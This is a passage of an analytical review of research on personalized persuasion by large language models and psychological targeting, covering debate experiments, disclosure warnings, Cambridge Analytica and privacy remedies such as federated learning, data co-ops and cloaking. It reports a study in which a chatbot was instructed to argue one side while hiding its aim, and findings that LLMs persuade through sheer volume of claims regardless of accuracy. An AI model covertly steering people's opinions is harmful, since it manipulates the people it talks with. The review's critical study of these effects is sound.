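Teeny and Matz are right that a null result with demographics leaves open whether personalizing by personality works. But asking when personalization works assumes that it sometimes beats a good generic message, and the Rome ads were the best evidence for this in Matz's own LLM experiments.

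Other researchers have found mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that customized LLM messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalized messages raised more than generic ones in one of its two studies, and messages personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

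This matters for automation because the first step, inferring people's traits, produces so many mistakes. Matz and colleagues took their participants' traits from questionnaires, so their 2024 studies did not test the two steps together. With inferences as accurate as those of Peters and Matz, about 41% of people would be placed on the wrong side of the median. If a matching message gained one point over a generic one and a mismatched message lost one and a half, tailoring to everyone's predicted side would do slightly worse than sending everyone the generic message. A sender could limit the damage by tailoring messages only for people with extreme predictions, but fewer people would then receive tailored messages.

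### Personalization in conversation

The clearest evidence that personalization can help comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

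The best-known result is that personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent. This figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% over the same human baseline, which was not statistically significant. Personalization therefore multiplied the odds of greater agreement with GPT-4 by about 1.5 (P = 0.04). The personalization used simple demographics, which makes it harder to attribute the null result of Hackenburg and Margetts to the use of demographics.

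A much larger study found a much smaller benefit from personalization. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about political issues. For some participants, the model's instructions included their initial opinion and their own explanation of it. Other versions used models trained on this information plus demographics and political views. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any experiment added more than one point. By comparison, a basic prompt had an effect of 8.34 points, and telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29.

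Personalization worked, but it added only about a twentieth to what a basic prompt could achieve. A campaign might still use it, since it costs almost nothing once the data are available. The gain may be small partly because any chatbot can adapt to what a person says during the conversation, so a profile adds little. Salvi and colleagues also restricted GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one.

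More recent work suggests why a strong generic message is hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with elite debaters, including four world champions. The LLMs shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an LLM to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

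The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on the claims being true. LLMs also raised almost 15 pence more for charity, out of a £1 bonus, than professional fundraisers did. After five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable.

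These experiments did not test personalization, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear the argument they are most receptive to. If so, presenting many generic claims could achieve some of the effect of tailoring without any personal data.

Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, review this field and propose classifying its studies by the personal information they use, how complex the personalization is, and how the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about the review, says the common theme of existing research is that individualized messages do better than generic ones. This overstates the results of the experiments above. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) is more cautious, noting that large studies have found personalization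 adds little value over strong generic prompts.

The classification is still useful because it shows what the large experiments left out. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor the 2025 conversation study gave the LLM a measured personality profile. Teeny and Matz could therefore be right that psychological data would work better, but they need an experiment of similar size to show it.

### Disclosure and warnings

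If personalized messages influence people, telling them how the messages were made might protect them. In study 1b, Matz and colleagues told one group that an AI had written the ads, and told another that the AI had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither notice detectably changed the matching effect, but with 471 people divided among three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

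Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct warning in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They used real political ads from Facebook, not LLM-written ones, and chose participants high or low in openness. Each person rated five mismatched ads, five matching ads, and five matching ads with a popup warning. In the later studies, the popup said the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

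| Study | People | Mismatched | Matching | Matching with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The figures are average ratings of persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, because any reduction was smaller than 0.126 points, their threshold for a difference that matters. But the advantage of matching was itself only about 0.15 to 0.21 points. They estimate that the warning removed about an eighth of this advantage in the first study, a fifth in the second and more than a third in the third, though only the last reduction was statistically significant. The warnings clearly failed to eliminate the advantage, but they may have reduced it.

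A different kind of notice, which disclosed a chatbot's instructions, worked much better in a recent test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with an LLM that argued for one side. Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. They moved by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

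The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions, however, revealed an aim that the chatbot was hiding. The notices in Matz's study may have had so little effect because people already know that an iPhone ad is trying to sell an iPhone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test personalized messages. They also revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which made people wary.

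## What does Matz want done about psychological targeting?

Matz wants to restrict psychological targeting without abolishing it. She has written since 2018 that the same methods can help people or exploit them, and that view has hardly changed. She has changed her mind more about who should restrict targeting. She has lost confidence that informed users can protect themselves, and now wants laws, technology and new kinds of organisation to provide most of the protection.

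### Cambridge Analytica

Many people first heard of psychological targeting through Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized computers and files from the firm and later sent its final conclusions to Parliament in a letter (ICO, 2020).

In June 2014, Kogan's company agreed to sell data from his quiz app to SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's parent. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, mostly the users' friends. SCL received data on about 30 million American voters and matched them to its own files by name, date of birth and location. A record could then contain a voter's name, address, voting habits, likely party and predicted personality. The firm used such predictions to find groups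 of similar people to advertise to.

The firm advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. The most detailed file the ICO listed had 3,000 data points each on 100 million people. The firm mostly used free, standard software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data hadn't been used to train the models. Some of its own staff were sceptical. The ICO couldn't determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, and nobody has publicly shown that the firm's ads changed how Americans voted.

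The firm broke the law whether or not its ads worked. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that it had obtained the data by deception. The app promised users that it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected the IDs that linked them to their Facebook profiles.

In January 2018, two months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Matz wrote for Columbia Business School that the truth of the claims about the 2016 election was uncertain, but that her findings illustrated how someone could use such methods to manipulate people. She drew a stronger lesson in *Psychological Targeting* (Matz, 2023), where she wrote that the firm "allegedly" profiled millions of people and played on their fears, and that the case made it abundantly clear that targeting could become a weapon. The case shows that a company tried to use targeting this way, but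 it is poor evidence that the attempt worked. Matz's own field experiments measured purchases, app installations and savings, which may be easier to change than votes.

She has also seen a good side to political targeting. Matz lists among her 2018 publications a *Wired* article titled "Psychological microtargeting could actually save politics". A year later, she and two co-authors named a ban on psychological targeting in political campaigns as one possible regulation. Someone can consistently believe that political targeting has good uses and that its bad uses justify a ban, but a ban would prevent the good uses too.

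### The uses she defends

Her favourite examples are cases where people already want to do something but find it hard. In the 2018 Columbia article, she suggested encouraging people to save by having extraverts imagine a summer holiday with friends and introverts imagine a more comfortable home. She later tested such messages with SaverLife. In "The Promise of Personality Science in the Digital Age" (2023), she and seven co-authors proposed using psychological targeting to personalize programmes that help people change their behaviour.

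The same techniques could also work against people. In 2018, Matz gave the example of an online casino that advertises to impulsive people, who are more prone to pathological gambling. A savings message and a casino ad might use the same trait and even the same model, so a regulator can't tell them apart by their technology and would have to look at their purpose. That is harder to judge when a bank's message about saving also steers people into the bank's own high-fee account.

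Some of her examples rest on weaker evidence than she suggests. In the 2023 essay, she wrote that her research had been used to detect early signs of depression. In *Privacy isn't dead, it's just that tech companies have made it inconvenient*, Matz (2026) warned that location data can reveal whether someone may be at risk of it. But in the national sample she and her colleagues studied in 2021, location data predicted depression barely better than random guessing. That makes the data less useful to doctors and snoops, but an insurer that wrongly marks someone as depressed could still charge them more, and they might never find out why.

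### AI and shared experience

In interviews about her 2025 book, *Mindmasters*, Matz has also worried about what personalization does to people who enjoy it. She told Cox (2025), in *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, that AI could make her a James Bond film with her favourite actors and a plot written for her. She might love it but would have nobody to discuss it with. She thinks algorithms that learn what people already like could make them narrower and "totally boring", and that people who see entirely different news have no common ground for political discussion. She said this was already happening, though she gave no figures.

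Matz suggests an "explorer mode" that would let people see someone else's feed. Facebook could show a professor in New York what a fifty-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio sees. Matz doubts that many people would use it often, and she accepts that it might backfire, because a feed full of appalling posts could produce disgust instead of empathy. She still wants the option to exist. A real person's feed could reveal much of the same information as their data, so it would be safer to show an average feed for people like the farmer.

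### Why she thinks consent fails

In *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting*, Matz, Appel and Kosinski (2020) argue that psychological targeting blurs the line between public and private information. Someone may be happy for everyone to see which brands and news sites they like on Facebook, but consider their personality or politics private. If a model can infer their personality or politics from those Likes, the Likes are both public and private. The three also explained their argument in *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (LSE Business Review, 2019).

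This undermines the usual practice of showing people terms and asking them to agree. People can't make an informed choice about sharing their location unless they know what a company could infer from it, and most don't. So the authors propose asking how a company uses data, as well as what it collects. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity and say that a company violates privacy when it uses data in a context or for a purpose the user didn't agree to. They cite a Pew survey in which 75% of social media users accepted the use of their data to recommend events, but only 37% accepted it for political messages.

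This still relies on consent, which the authors have just called inadequate, but the decision is easier for people to make. Most people can say whether they want a political party to use their Likes, even though hardly anyone can say what those Likes reveal. Enforcement is difficult because an outsider who sees an ad usually can't tell which data or inferences led to it.

*Mindmasters* compares this exposure to life in a village. Matz grew up in a small German village where everyone knew everyone, and she felt that very little of her life could be private. Unlike villagers, who can watch each other, Facebook users can't see most of what Facebook infers about them.

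In her 2026 article, Matz rejects two reasons people give for not worrying about their data. Some say that sharing it is worthwhile because they get maps and film recommendations. She replies that the benefits are immediate but the drawbacks are vague, and that people would surely prefer to have both the services and their privacy. Others say they have nothing to hide. She replies that they can't know who will hold their data later. Census records of religion helped the Nazis persecute Jews, and after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, search histories and location data could be used against women who sought abortions.

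The second reply is stronger, and it doesn't depend on personality models being accurate. A record of a clinic visit is dangerous even if no one uses it to infer anything about the patient's personality.

Matz doesn't think the way to protect people's privacy is to give them more control over their data. Her 2022 *Wired* article was titled "Now isn't the time to give users control over their data", and a year later she wrote that nobody has the knowledge, time and energy to police everyone who uses their data. In 2025 she told Cox that she had recently become "a lot less optimistic" about data literacy, which she considers necessary but not sufficient. She admitted clicking "accept all" herself when her baby is crying. She still advises people on how to protect themselves, as in NPR's *A data scientist on how AI is being used to profile you* (2025), but she doesn't expect that to be enough.

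### Protective defaults

Privacy by design means building protection into a product from the start. The simplest version is to change the default. People now often have to find a setting and opt out to stop a company from using their data. Matz wants companies to ask them to opt in instead, so that anyone who does nothing is protected.

Defaults work because most people don't change them. But a company that profits from data will try hard to get people to opt in, and may refuse to serve anyone who doesn't. Matz says many companies already make people choose between sharing their data and losing the service, and that people will probably choose convenience. An opt-in rule therefore needs a second rule that lets people refuse and keep using the service.

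EU law already does some of what she wants. The General Data Protection Regulation makes companies disclose what data they collect and why, and requires data protection by design and by default. Since October 2025, EU rules on political advertising have also required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political ads online, and have banned profiling that uses sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. These rules fall short of the ban that Matz and her co-authors mentioned in 2019. Personality is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so a campaign could still target consenting voters by how extraverted they are.

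### Federated learning

Matz told Cox that she finds federated learning more interesting than new defaults, and that mandating it would be "a much more promising solution". In federated learning, a company sends its current model to many people's devices, such as phones. Each device improves the model using its owner's data and sends back only the changes, so the raw data stay on the device. The company combines the changes into a better model and repeats the process. Her example is Apple, which she says trains Siri this way instead of collecting everyone's speech on a central server.

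The changes can still reveal the data. Suppose a model predicts extraversion by adding up a weight for each Facebook Like. If a phone trains it on one person with the standard method, the weight for Like *j* changes by

−η(p − y)xⱼ

where p is the model's prediction, y is the person's actual score, η is a small constant, and xⱼ is 1 if the person has that Like and 0 if not. Only the weights for that person's own Likes change, so anyone who sees the update can read off the whole list. Larger models make this harder, but not always impossible. Engineers can add random noise to the updates, which makes the model less accurate, or combine the updates from many phones before the company sees any of them.

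Matz claims only that this "somewhat" protects personal data, which is fair. She also says that people would not have to trust a company to refrain from collecting data. That is too optimistic. The company usually writes the software that controls what data leaves the phone, so users would still need someone to inspect it.

Federated learning also doesn't stop companies from using targeting to influence people. A phone could infer that its owner is impulsive, then choose and display a casino ad without sending any personal data to anyone, and the targeting would work just as well. To prevent that, a law would have to restrict what companies may use a model for. Matz and her co-authors argued for such restrictions in 2019.

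### Data co-ops

A data co-op is a member-owned organisation that pools and manages its members' data for their benefit. Matz was already recommending co-ops in her 2023 essay, along with data trusts, which have a similar legal duty to act in people's interests. In *An Excerpt from Mindmasters*, she explains the idea through her family's vineyards. They were too small to produce wine, and a big winery would have dictated the price, so the family took its grapes to a winemakers' co-op. The co-op could afford good equipment and expert staff because it pooled the harvests of many families.

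Matz thinks data are more useful when people pool them, because one person's medical record reveals little about what causes a disease, but thousands of records might reveal a lot. She wrote the book while pregnant and confused by contradictory advice, and she imagines a co-op of expectant mothers who share genetic data, readings from wearables and health records to find risk factors and give each member personal predictions. Members would join because they share a goal, govern the co-op together, and choose which data to contribute. Its managers would be legally obliged to act in the members' interest. The co-op would also have a reason to adopt federated learning, unlike Facebook, which profits from seeing as much data as possible.

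That example is hypothetical, but health data co-ops do exist. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit, lets people store their health data and decide which research projects may use it.

Co-ops have to attract members before they have much to offer. A model of pregnancy risks needs data from many pregnancies, including many with rare complications, so the first thousand members would get little from it. Those who join early may also be healthier or richer than other mothers, and the dropout and depression studies showed that a model can fail on people unlike those it was trained on.

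Data co-ops also need money. The winemakers' co-op paid for its equipment by selling wine and grapes. Matz suggests that some data co-ops could help members sell their data, and that "20 million allies" would have real bargaining power. But a co-op that depends on data sales has a reason to sell more data, which is the problem it was meant to solve. A co-op that doesn't sell data would have to charge fees or find grants.

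A co-op's bargaining power also depends on its members being able to withhold their data. Facebook and Google would keep the data they already have on members and go on collecting more. Co-ops therefore look most promising for data that no company has already gathered in one place, such as the records of people with a rare disease, and would do less about advertising.

Matz also wants stricter antitrust enforcement. In 2018 she co-wrote a *Fortune* article, "There's still time to stop the tech monopoly takeover", and in 2025 she said she had become more optimistic that such enforcement would happen. She rejects the argument that breaking up large technology companies would stop them innovating, saying that nobody knows whether it would and that constraints often lead companies to innovate differently. A break-up would limit how many kinds of data one company can combine, but a smaller company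 could still infer a lot from a single kind.

### Hiding part of a digital footprint

Matz has also studied a way to give individuals more control. Facebook removed sensitive interests such as "Gay Pride" from its advertising categories, but an algorithm can infer the same interests from other Likes. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016) proposed a "cloaking device", which would show people the few Likes that led to an inference and let them hide those Likes from the algorithm.

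In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023), Goethals, Matz and colleagues tested how long this protection lasts. The study, published in *Big Data* in 2025, used the Likes of 220,489 Americans in the myPersonality dataset. For each person a model flagged as, for example, Republican, the researchers searched for the smallest set of Likes whose removal would bring the person's score below the threshold for that label.

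| Inference | AUC | Average Likes among people in the group | Likes to hide, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.95 | 87 | 8 |
| Woman | 0.95 | 112 | 6 |
| Gay man | 0.89 | 104 | 4 |
| Lesbian | 0.78 | 111 | 2 |
| Democrat | 0.77 | 134 | 3 |
| Republican | 0.82 | 124 | 6 |

People need to hide very few Likes at first, but the protection doesn't last. More than 80% of those flagged as Republican would be flagged again later, because they went on liking similar pages. Hiding as few Likes as possible makes this likely, because it leaves their score just below the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and someone's Likes add up to 12, hiding one worth 2.5 lowers the score to 9.5, and a new Like worth 0.6 raises it above 10 again.

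Goethals and colleagues therefore tried hiding whole groups of related Likes. This protected people for longer but also made other predictions less accurate, including ones people might want. Someone who hides their sexual orientation may also hide part of their openness to experience, and get worse music recommendations.

The threshold makes cloaking look more protective than it is. The models flagged only the 5% to 8% of people with the highest scores, so someone just below the threshold still looks much more Republican than average. An advertiser wanting a larger audience could lower the threshold and find them again. Cloaking also depends on the platform to honour the request, and the platform keeps the hidden data. Still, cloaking could suit Matz's preference for easy protection if a platform offered one switch for each trait and did the rest.

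### Does publishing this research help manipulators?

When the 2017 advertising paper appeared, some critics on Twitter blamed its authors for showing that psychological persuasion works. Kosinski replied that telling people a flu virus is deadly doesn't make it deadly (Morgan, 2018, *Michal Kosinski*). He argued that companies and governments already had far more data and staff than any university group, and that academics were the ones who could warn the public. He conceded that the warning might also give "some bad guys some bad ideas".

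Prichard, whose article does not discuss Matz by name, puts more responsibility on researchers. He argues that psychologists can't treat their science as neutral once others use it to manipulate voters. He wants them to campaign for people's right to know who uses their data, teach students to recognise propaganda, and think carefully before taking money from industry or the military.

Matz's answer is closer to Kosinski's. In 2018 she wrote that the technology already existed and called for "a rigorous public debate" about when to allow it. According to the 2019 post, she and her co-authors had spoken publicly about the risks as well as the opportunities, but people listened only after Cambridge Analytica. She also co-wrote an ethics checklist for behavioural scientists in 2017.

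The 2017 paper can't have guided Cambridge Analytica's work on the 2016 election, since it came out a year later. Earlier academic work on Likes and personality could have, because Kogan brought that approach to the firm. But publication has probably protected people too. According to Morgan, Facebook made Likes private by default within weeks of Kosinski's 2013 paper on what Likes reveal.

Researchers who argue that the public needs to know what works must also describe accurately how well it works. Matz's 2018 article for Columbia Business School credits the beauty campaign with up to 40% more clicks and nearly 50% more purchases than "mismatched or un-personalized ads", but matching made almost no difference to clicks in that campaign, and it included no unpersonalized ad. Such exaggeration can make regulators worry about the wrong things, and it helps future companies like Cambridge Analytica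 sell their services.
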